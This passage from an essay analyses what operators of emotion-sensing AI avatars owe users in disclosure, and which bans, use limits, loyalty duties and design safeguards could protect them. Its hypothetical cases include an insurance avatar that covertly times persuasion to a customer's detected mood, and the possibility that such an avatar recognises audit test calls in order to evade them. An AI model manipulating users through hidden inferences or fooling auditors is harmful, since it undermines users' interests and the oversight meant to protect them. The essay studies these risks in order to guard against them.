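Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference with a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, her friends put fine martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing, so she can weigh the temptation and resist it. In the other, different friends want her to stay sober. Knowing she worries about her weight, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say only the second group manipulated her, although the articles were accurate and she is better off.

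The insurance call has a lot in common with the second version. The avatar's explanation of the remaining balance is true, and the customer may be glad to hear it, but its timing depends on a reading she doesn't know about. Susser and colleagues list three marks of a manipulative practice, though they strictly require only the first: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets the individual. Here the reason for the timing is hidden, and the explanation is targeted at her. It also exploits a weakness if the insurer has chosen the moment when she is least likely to object.

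Susser and colleagues' account judges the practice by what a reasonable person would expect it to do, so a critic doesn't have to prove that this customer would otherwise have disputed the payout. That helps when the evidence that sensing persuades anyone is so thin. The wrong also doesn't depend on a bad outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would choose better. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes the threat to autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss. The customer could therefore have a complaint even if her payout was fair, though it would be a small one if the avatar had only softened its voice.

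On this account, manipulation also requires that someone intend to hide the influence. If a speech model has learned to soothe unhappy callers, that behavior is not manipulation by itself, but the company behind the model might be manipulating callers if it discovers the behavior and decides not to disclose it.

### Critics who say manipulation can be open

Many philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, and these are easy to notice. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a father who doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She knows exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

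Susser and colleagues reply that such a person either couldn't resist, in which case the father coerced her, or could have resisted and was moved by bad reasons. Both descriptions are strained. Few people would say that the father coerced her, and the second puts his campaign in the same class as an honest offer of overtime pay.

Hiddenness isn't enough for manipulation either. Klenk's example is a nurse who helps with an operation without the patient noticing. He proposes that manipulators are careless in that they choose what works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers the word "indifferent," since many manipulators plan their schemes with great care. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues instead that all ordinary manipulation leads people into mistakes. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds that philosophy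 still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

If the critics are right, an insurer could disclose everything and still manipulate its customers. Its avatar might say, "I can hear how worried you are, and a dispute would keep your family waiting for months." That statement hides nothing, and it tells the customer what the avatar inferred from her voice. On Klenk's account, the insurer would still be manipulating her if it chose those words because they stop disputes, without caring whether disputing the payout would be sensible.

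The third premise survives this objection because it doesn't depend on a definition of manipulation, only on the more modest claim that people defend themselves less well against influence they can't identify. The daughter can tell her father to stop, or book the trip and not mention it, but the insurance customer can't tell the avatar to stop timing its explanations to her facial expressions if she doesn't know that it does. The critics do show that disclosing a practice doesn't prove it acceptable.

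The premise goes too far in saying that people "cannot" guard their interests. They have general defenses that work even against influences they have never heard of. The customer could sleep on the offer, show it to a friend, or read her policy before accepting. But people tend to use these defenses when they are suspicious, and a warm, attentive avatar gives her little reason to be.

### How much a company would have to reveal

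The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs doesn't explain the psychology that makes them effective, and Sunstein asks whether it would have to do so to avoid manipulating smokers.

Susser and colleagues answer that people manage without full explanations because they can rely on reasonable assumptions. Anyone who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can tell that the health authorities are using disgust to discourage smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had in fact bribed officials to drive smokers toward drink. A company must therefore disclose whatever its customers would otherwise get wrong, if the mistake would matter to their decision.

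This test helps decide which of the five levels of disclosure an operator owes. The insurance customer would probably assume that the avatar responds only to her words, and that its warmth is its normal manner or courtesy. If the insurer analyzes her voice and uses the result to reduce disputes, both assumptions are false. She needs level 2 to correct the first assumption, and a general form of level 5 that includes the purpose to correct the second, such as "If you sound unhappy with an offer, the avatar explains it further, which makes people less likely to dispute it."

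She doesn't obviously need a running display of level 4. Knowing that the avatar estimated her frustration at 31% a moment ago wouldn't correct any important assumption, unless the insurer kept the figure or used it in a way she wouldn't expect. The strongest philosophical case for disclosure therefore supports explaining the method and its purpose, rather than disclosing at the most detailed level available.

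### Premise 4: Help at an acceptable cost

The last premise is that disclosure would work and wouldn't be too burdensome. The claim that it would work is the weakest part of the argument, because the notices tested in experiments so far have seldom clearly changed what people did.

The objections about the drawbacks of disclosure each apply to particular levels. Wrong readings are a problem for level 4 because a calm customer who is told she seems frustrated may come to believe it. But if the avatar says nothing, it still acts on the wrong reading, and she loses the chance to correct it. A company can reduce the risk of misleading her by having the avatar report the signal and leave the conclusion to her. For example, the avatar could say, "You've gone quiet. Is something about the amount not right?"

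Notice fatigue is mainly an objection to levels 1 to 3, and the remedy is to say less at the start of the call. One sentence that discloses the sensing and its purpose would be more useful to her than three accurate notices that leave out the purpose. The insurer could provide the rest on request.

Live disclosure can also undermine what the person came for. Someone describing a bereavement to a therapist avatar shouldn't have to hear that it has detected sadness. This is a strong objection to interrupting people, but not to telling them before or afterward.

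Operators may worry that users will game the system. If customers learn that an insurer's avatar gives fuller explanations to people who sound upset, some will fake an upset voice, which takes a few extra minutes of the insurer's time. If the avatar gives better offers to people who sound upset, disclosure would be expensive, but the problem would be the rule that rewards sounding upset. Other customers would respond by hiding their emotions. An insurer might call that gaming too, but these customers would be protecting their own interests, which is what disclosure is supposed to let them do under the fourth premise. The worry is more serious where hiding a state could hurt the user, as when a suicidal patient learns which signs cause the avatar to bring in a human and then conceals them. The operator could tell patients that the avatar will call for help if they seem to be in danger, without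 revealing the exact triggers.

A company may object that disclosure would make its avatar less effective. Whether that counts against disclosure depends on how the avatar achieves its effect. A patient might relax less with a therapist avatar after hearing how it detects tension, and that would be a real loss to the patient. But if fewer insurance customers accept low payouts after learning how the avatar times its explanations, the insurer loses money it was making from their ignorance, which is hardly a reason for them to accept being kept ignorant.

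The most serious objection is that notice can make a bad practice look respectable. American privacy law has long let companies use personal data largely as they wish, so long as they describe the use somewhere in their terms. Diamantis recalls that this approach, called notice and choice, came to mean "anything goes." Nissenbaum criticizes it as purely procedural, because it treats any practice as respecting privacy once people have received notice and had the chance to refuse. An insurer could tell a customer about its mood readings, then treat the customer's staying on the line as permission.

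This shows that disclosure shouldn't count as consent or excuse a practice that is wrong for other reasons. It doesn't show that silence would be better, since an insurer that says nothing also does as it likes. Susser and colleagues would agree that disclosure has these limits. Their account supports the third premise, but they conclude that people can't be left to resist hidden influence on their own, so notice can't be the whole remedy.

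### The argument applied to four cases

These changes narrow the argument. An operator that draws inferences about people in ways they wouldn't expect, and uses those inferences to influence them, has a duty to tell them whatever would correct their mistaken assumptions. It owes them more disclosure when its interests conflict with theirs, and less when disclosure would spoil something they want. The table shows what the argument supports in four cases.

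| | Insurance avatar | Therapist avatar | Aid for an autistic user | Salesperson with an earpiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: It is an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about the software behind the salesperson |
| 2: It senses the user | Yes, before the call | Yes, before treatment | Yes, during setup | Yes, before the sale |
| 3: Kinds of inference | Yes | Yes | Yes, with known weaknesses | Yes |
| 4: The current inference | On request, and whenever it goes on file or affects the claim | At a time the patient has agreed to, and when it triggers action | Always, since this is the service | On request |
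| 5: Effect on what it says | As a general rule, with its purpose | As a general rule | If it gives advice | As a general rule, with its purpose |

#### The insurance avatar

All four premises apply to the insurance avatar, and the insurer has a clear conflict of interest. It owes the customer disclosure at levels 2 and 3 and a truthful statement of the rule and its purpose. Level 4 matters if the insurer keeps the reading after the conversation. If it writes "hostile" in her file, it should tell her without being asked, because she can't challenge a note she has no reason to think exists.

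#### The therapist avatar

A patient who talks to a therapist avatar has come in order to be influenced, and expects it to pay attention to more than words. Much of what a good therapist does, such as waiting or lowering their voice, is neither argument nor trickery. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* argues more generally that much influence lies between persuasion and coercion without being manipulation. If the avatar reads the patient only to help, the third premise is much weaker.

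The first premise is still strong because the readings are so sensitive. Nissenbaum argues that medical confidentiality protects more than the patient's own interests. People who fear that information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care and can put others at risk. A patient who discovered by accident that the avatar had been scoring their face might react the same way. So the clinic should explain, before treatment, what the avatar senses and who receives the results.

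The patient can also decide in advance when to hear level 4. Some might want the avatar to mention what it notices as they talk, while others might prefer a summary at the end or nothing at all. This agreement answers the objection about interrupting therapy without leaving the choice to the operator. It shouldn't cover readings that lead to action. If the avatar infers that the patient is in danger and alerts a human, the patient should learn what it inferred, at the latest when the emergency is over.

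The case changes if the operator earns money from each month of use. If its avatar detected loneliness and became more affectionate whenever a user was about to cancel, the operator would be using therapy as a sales technique and would have the same duty as the insurer to state its purpose.

#### The aid for an autistic user

An on-screen assistant could help an autistic person who often can't tell that they are becoming overwhelmed until it is too late to leave the room. It would monitor their face and voice and alert them when the signs appear. The user would have chosen the assistant to get these inferences about their current state, so it would be useless if it didn't disclose them.

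The argument from hidden influence barely applies here. The stronger reason for disclosure is that users rely on the aid's reading because they can't easily check it. If the aid was trained on people whose expressions differ from the user's, it may mistake the user's concentration for distress, and the user may believe it. Users therefore need to know how often the aid is wrong about people like them. It might also be better for the aid to report signals than conclusions. If it said "You're speaking faster than you were ten minutes ago," users could judge for themselves what the change means and, over time, learn which changes matter.

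This depends on the reading going only to the user. If an employer supplied the aid and received a copy of the readings, the subject and the type of information would be the same, but the recipient would be different, and the user would need to know that. A level 4 display could show the user every inference without revealing that their manager was reading them too.

#### The salesperson with an earpiece

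Suppose the insurer replaces the avatar with people who sell its policies over video. The same software analyzes each customer, and a voice in the salesperson's ear says "hesitating" or "mention the discount now." The customer can see that the salesperson is human, and so has no false belief for the usual level 1 statement to correct.

Every premise still applies, and the first is stronger than before. People might at least wonder what an avatar's software can detect, but when they face a person, they assume that only a person is reading them, and they know roughly how good people are at that. The salesperson should therefore say, before the sales pitch, that software is analyzing the customer's face and voice and suggesting what to say. Customers already know that a salesperson wants to sell, but they don't know about the prompts, which an honest sales manner doesn't reveal.

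A salesperson who hears "she's anxious about money, push now" from the software can refuse, and the customer can ask what the software said. But level 5 is harder to establish for a salesperson than for an avatar, so the avatar is easier to hold to account in that respect. A developer can delete the mood note and make the avatar answer again, whereas the salesperson may not know whether they would have mentioned the discount without the prompt.

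The earpiece case also shows that a duty limited to avatars would be easy to escape, because the insurer could keep the camera, the perception model and the timing, and pay a person to read out the lines.

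## Protections that do not depend on disclosure

Even with full disclosure, the insurance customer would have to notice the statement, understand it and act on it during a call about money she needs. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief on AI agents, add that disclosure works only for people who have an alternative if they dislike the terms, and she has none in the middle of a claim.

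Other protections limit what the insurer may do, whether or not the user reads a disclosure. The law could ban the inference, restrict its use, or require the insurer to act in the user's interest. Engineers could also design the avatar so that some uses are impossible or leave a record.

### Banning the inference

A ban protects people who have never heard of it. The workplace ban covers an employee in the EU even if she doesn't know that software could read her voice, and her employer can't get around it by telling her about the software.

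A ban on inferences also removes their benefits. Wei and colleagues cite coaching systems that use bodily signals to respond to stress or fatigue. A general ban on inferring emotions from faces and voices would take away the autistic user's aid. A ban limited to claims handling would allow the aid, and the customer would lose little, since an avatar can explain a payout without inferring her mood.

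A ban can also be temporary. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) argues that proposed bans on companion bots for children are really recalls, which keep a product off the market until its maker redesigns it to meet safety standards. Because every company faces the same minimum standard, none loses business to a less careful rival. Mood reading in claims calls could likewise return once an insurer showed that its software recognizes frustration reliably and doesn't reduce what customers get.

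Some dispute this approach even for children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, advises against banning chatbots for all minors and recommends measures such as parental controls.

A ban is hardest to apply to a speech model that responds to tone without producing a label. Covering such models might in practice require the insurer to turn speech into text first, so that the customer's tone never reached the language model. Inspectors could check that fairly easily, but the avatar would understand customers less well.

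### Limiting what the inference is for

Laws can regulate what goes into a system or what comes out of it. Noema's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* contrasts a Colorado law that requires explicit consent for the use of neural data with the EU's ban on subliminal messages. A limit on use instead regulates how inputs can shape outputs. Under such a limit, an avatar could detect that a customer is upset and could try to persuade her, but it couldn't use what it detected to do so.

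The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Louis Rosenberg, an augmented-reality pioneer. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) uses a model from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system toward a goal. A thermostat compares a house's temperature with a target, adjusts the heating, and measures again. A conversational agent could steer a person in the same way. The table applies the model to the insurance call.

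| Part of the loop | Heating | Insurance avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20°C | The customer accepts the payout |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Camera and microphone |
| Measured behavior | 18°C | A lowered gaze and a flat voice |
| Controller | Thermostat | The language model |
| Influence | More heat | Another explanation, in a warmer voice |

A persuasive AI agent tries to influence a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg would at least forbid platforms from "closing the loop" for persuasive purposes, for example by barring them from tracking emotional reactions through the voice, face or other biometrics. A therapist avatar could still use the same sensors to help a patient.

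Rosenberg's later *Conversational Agents* also suggests banning companies from storing data on which persuasive tactics work on each person. That would prevent the insurer from learning that this customer gives in when the avatar sounds concerned, but it might not stop the insurer from learning what works on quiet customers in general.

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) also proposes banning avatars that blend some of the user's facial features into their faces for marketing or propaganda. Research suggests this technique can increase trust, and a notice about emotion recognition wouldn't reveal its use.

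The main difficulty is deciding how much a ban should cover. Rosenberg acknowledges that people usually call these four steps a conversation. A salesperson who hears "that's too expensive" and mentions a discount has completed all four. Rosenberg's *Worried About AI* proposes barring AI systems from using verbal as well as emotional reactions to target people. Taken literally, this would stop a sales avatar from answering an objection. A ban limited to biometric signals is more workable, but it would not cover typed persuasion, where the evidence of AI's persuasive power is strongest.

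Rosenberg's warning that such loops could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed also goes beyond the evidence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar tightening of feedback in conversational AI, but calls it a hypothesis about design, not a demonstrated difference in effects. In the debate experiment that Rosenberg cites in support, GPT-4 had an advantage when it was given basic facts about its opponents, not readings of their faces. If the hypothesis is wrong, the limit still does companies little harm, because an insurer would only be giving up mood-based persuasion that gained it nothing.

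Helping and persuading are also hard to separate in the insurance call, since one explanation can do both. A practical rule might let the customer's mood affect how the avatar speaks but not what it offers or leaves out. The avatar could slow down or use plainer words if she sounded upset, but the payout, the options and any mention of her right to dispute the payout would have to stay the same. A warm voice can still persuade under this rule, so regulators could also test whether the insurer trains or adjusts its avatar to increase the share of customers who accept.

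US legislators are already considering limits on data use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes state proposals that range from limits on data collection to bans on selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. ITIF opposes a ban on targeted advertising and would require companies to disclose paid content instead.

Limits on use don't entirely remove the need for disclosure. Rosenberg still wants companies to tell people when they monitor emotional or physiological reactions. In VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn’t deepfakes but daily whispers*, Rosenberg also says an agent should tell people whenever it switches to promoting something for a third party.

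### A duty to act in the user's interest

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a lawyer acting for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending this idea to companies that hold personal data, notably in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

In *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age*, Balkin (2018) gives four reasons why the law recognizes fiduciary relationships. The fiduciary provides a service that depends on special expertise, it knows far more than its clients do, its knowledge makes them vulnerable, and they have to trust it to benefit from the service. Balkin argues that all four apply to companies such as Facebook and Google. As "information fiduciaries", these companies would have to keep people's data secure, share it only with partners who accept the same duties, and not use it to benefit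 themselves in ways that harm their users.

These duties would exist in addition to the contract, so a company couldn't escape them by rewriting its privacy policy. An insurer that announced "we analyze your voice to reduce disputes" would have disclosed its purpose honestly but might still have broken its duty of loyalty. The duties would also apply to the company that supplied the perception model when it received the data. Balkin wouldn't ban targeted advertising, but would forbid companies from manipulating or harming their users for profit.

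In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubt that the idea can work. *Symposium*, a summary of their criticism, points out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. The company's income comes from advertisers, so it has little incentive to put users first. A patient understands and approves the basic terms of seeing a doctor, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling such a company a loyal caretaker would distract legislators from its market power and business model.

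Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers the point about shareholders. The new duty would fall on the company, while the existing one falls on its directors, who must obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. Investment firms such as BlackRock already owe duties to their clients and also have shareholders. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. The reply is convincing on company law, but it doesn't show that the duty would be the best remedy, and Tuch doesn't claim that it does.

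The customer on the insurance call pays premiums, unlike a Facebook user, whose attention the company sells. But when she makes a claim, the insurer is on the other side of the negotiation. Complete loyalty to her would require it to argue for the largest payout she could get, so it would be acting for both sides, which a lawyer would have to refuse to do.

A narrower duty makes more sense. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) suggests that such a duty could be substantial yet less demanding than a full fiduciary obligation. The insurer could still contest her claim on its merits, but it could not use what it learned from her face and voice against her.

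The proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues would probably not protect her from the insurer's avatar, because it covers agents that users have authorized to act for them. It would cover an AI agent she sent to negotiate for her. The company behind that agent could use the data it collected only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to other uses. The proposal does include some disclosure, because the company would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence the agent.

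Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. By analogy, the customer wouldn't have to prove that the timing of the insurer's avatar lowered her payout. But she would rarely discover a breach, and her loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit, so a right to sue wouldn't be enough. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want legislation and government oversight. A draft US bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would set up a registry of agent providers and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment.

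### Designing the limits into the avatar

Some protections could be part of the avatar's design. The customer's phone could analyze her face and send the insurer only the word "frustrated." The insurer would then have no recording to search later for signs of depression. But it could still time its explanation, because the avatar needs only the label. On-device processing works much better for the autistic user's aid, because both the recording and the conclusion can stay with the user.

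On an ordinary video call, the insurer receives the customer's picture and voice anyway, so analyzing them on her phone would do little to protect her. Her phone could instead turn her speech into text and send only the text. She would still see and hear the avatar, but it couldn't respond to her tone, even if the insurer wanted it to. The avatar could still draw conclusions from her words.

Deleting the signals after each reply has a similar limit. It prevents the insurer from building a profile of her, but the insurer needs only one reading to influence her during the call. Deletion can also destroy evidence that the insurer misused the reading.

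Wei and colleagues end their study of covert heart-rate sensing with three design proposals they have not tested. The first is a persistent indicator that shows when an agent has access to bodily data and when it uses the data to adapt its replies, with more detail available on request. This is a form of disclosure, but it describes where the data goes instead of displaying an uncertain guess about the user. For example, "Your tone of voice is affecting these replies" doesn't suggest to the customer that she is frustrated.

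Their second proposal is a non-sensed mode, which people could choose at any point in the conversation without losing access to the service. This mode would have to remove both the signals and the instruction to adapt to them. If the instruction stays, the model may keep inferring a mood from the customer's words or respond as though it had a reading. In the researchers' earlier test, judges saw emotional adaptation about twice as often with the instruction alone as with neither the instruction nor the signals. If only the signals stay, the model may hardly use them, but they still leave the customer's control, and the insurer could start using them again by restoring the one-line instruction. A speech model that processes the customer's voice directly receives the signals as part of the audio, so the insurer would have to switch to a transcript.

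Customers who refuse sensing should keep their access and get the same waiting time and the same offer as everyone else. An insurer could draw conclusions from the refusal itself, for instance that the customer has something to hide. Customers also can't switch off sensing they don't know about, so the option to refuse depends on a notice unless every call starts with sensing off.

The third proposal is an audit trail that records which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. The log doesn't need to contain the signals themselves, which eases the conflict between deleting data and checking how a company used it. To find out whether users labeled "frustrated" were treated worse, an auditor would also need the labels or some other way to test the avatar.

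A single call would reveal little to an auditor. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares auditing these systems to financial regulators' surveillance of trading, which looks for patterns over time that no single trade would show.

### What the insurance customer would have to trust

The table compares these protections for the insurance avatar. All of them still require some disclosure, but three require it only to a regulator or auditor, who has more time and expertise than the customer.

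| Protection | Whom she has to trust | How a breach could come to light | Disclosure it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reading moods in claims calls | The regulator | Inspections, whistleblowers or test calls | Technical details, to the regulator |
| Limit on use | The insurer, whose sensors stay on | Different offers for people in different moods | Goals and instructions, to an auditor |
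| Duty of loyalty | The insurer, regulators and courts | Internal documents, or patterns across many calls | Conflicts of interest, to her |
| Processing on her device | The maker of the software | Experts examining what the device sends | What leaves the device, to her |
| Deleting signals | The insurer and its suppliers | Inspections of their storage, or a leak | The deletion rule, to her and an auditor |
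| Non-sensed mode | The insurer, unless her phone sends only text | Test calls with sensing on and off | That sensing exists and how to stop it, to her |
| Audit logs | The insurer to keep them complete, and an independent auditor | Mismatches between the logs and test calls | The logs, to the auditor |

Test calls appear several times because they don't require the insurer's honesty or any real customer's data. Suppose an auditor has actors make 200 calls about the same claim, using the same words but sounding calm in half the calls and upset in the other half. If the avatar mentions the right to dispute the payout in 90 of the calm calls and 60 of the upset ones (invented figures), the insurer has probably broken the limit on use, regardless of its instructions. The insurer would have to keep the avatar from recognizing test calls the way Volkswagen's cars recognized emissions tests.

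A ban on mood reading in claims calls would be the simplest protection for this customer, since it requires the least trust in the insurer and she would lose little. A limit on use would preserve more of the help, such as slower explanations for people who sound confused, but it would need regular testing. A regulator could combine the two by allowing mood reading only in avatars that pass the test calls and withdrawing permission from any that later fail.
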